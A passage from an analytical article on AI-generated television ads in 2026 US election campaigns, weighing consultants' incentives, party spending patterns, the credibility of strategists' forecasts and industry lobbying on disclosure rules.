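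Spending patterns give this argument some support. In the elections that Martin and Peskowitz studied, Democratic House candidates who were very likely to lose spent almost $800,000 less on television than Democrats in toss-up races. Republican spending depended less on how close the race was. Consultants whose pay rises with airtime may have had more influence over Republican campaigns, but other differences between the parties' candidates could also explain this pattern.

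Sheingate's argument explains why campaigns spend so much on airtime better than it explains why they use AI in the ads. Television ads have small effects, so buying them can make sense in a close race. They also bring in commissions, whereas switching from filming to AI does so only if the client spends the savings on more airtime.

### How much weight their forecasts deserve

Strategists and ad makers are good sources on what they will do next, because they make the decisions. But their claims that AI is essential or gets attention are weak evidence that it affects votes, especially if the speaker sells AI-generated ads.

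Statements that go against the speaker's interests are more credible. An ad maker who sells AI-assisted work had no obvious reason to write that AI had added hours to his week, and operatives who warned of a backlash were discouraging a service their industry sells. Talarico's boast of using only humans is less credible because it was itself a campaign message.

The AAPC, the consultants' trade group, is lobbying for federal rules that would override state disclosure laws and require labels only on "deceptive" AI content, according to Raw Story. It would have little reason to do so if it expected its members to give up AI-generated ads soon.

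Public statements can also hide what a campaign is doing. Schneier on Security notes that Trump's 2016 campaign publicly dismissed data-driven strategy while relying heavily on digital advertising, and says the most important uses of AI in 2026 may not become known until 2027 or later.

The next good evidence will come from the 2027 governor's races in Kentucky, Louisiana and Mississippi. If the outside groups that ran AI-generated TV ads in 2026 return to filmed ads in those races, the predictions that AI-generated ads will stay will have been wrong about the best-funded sponsors.
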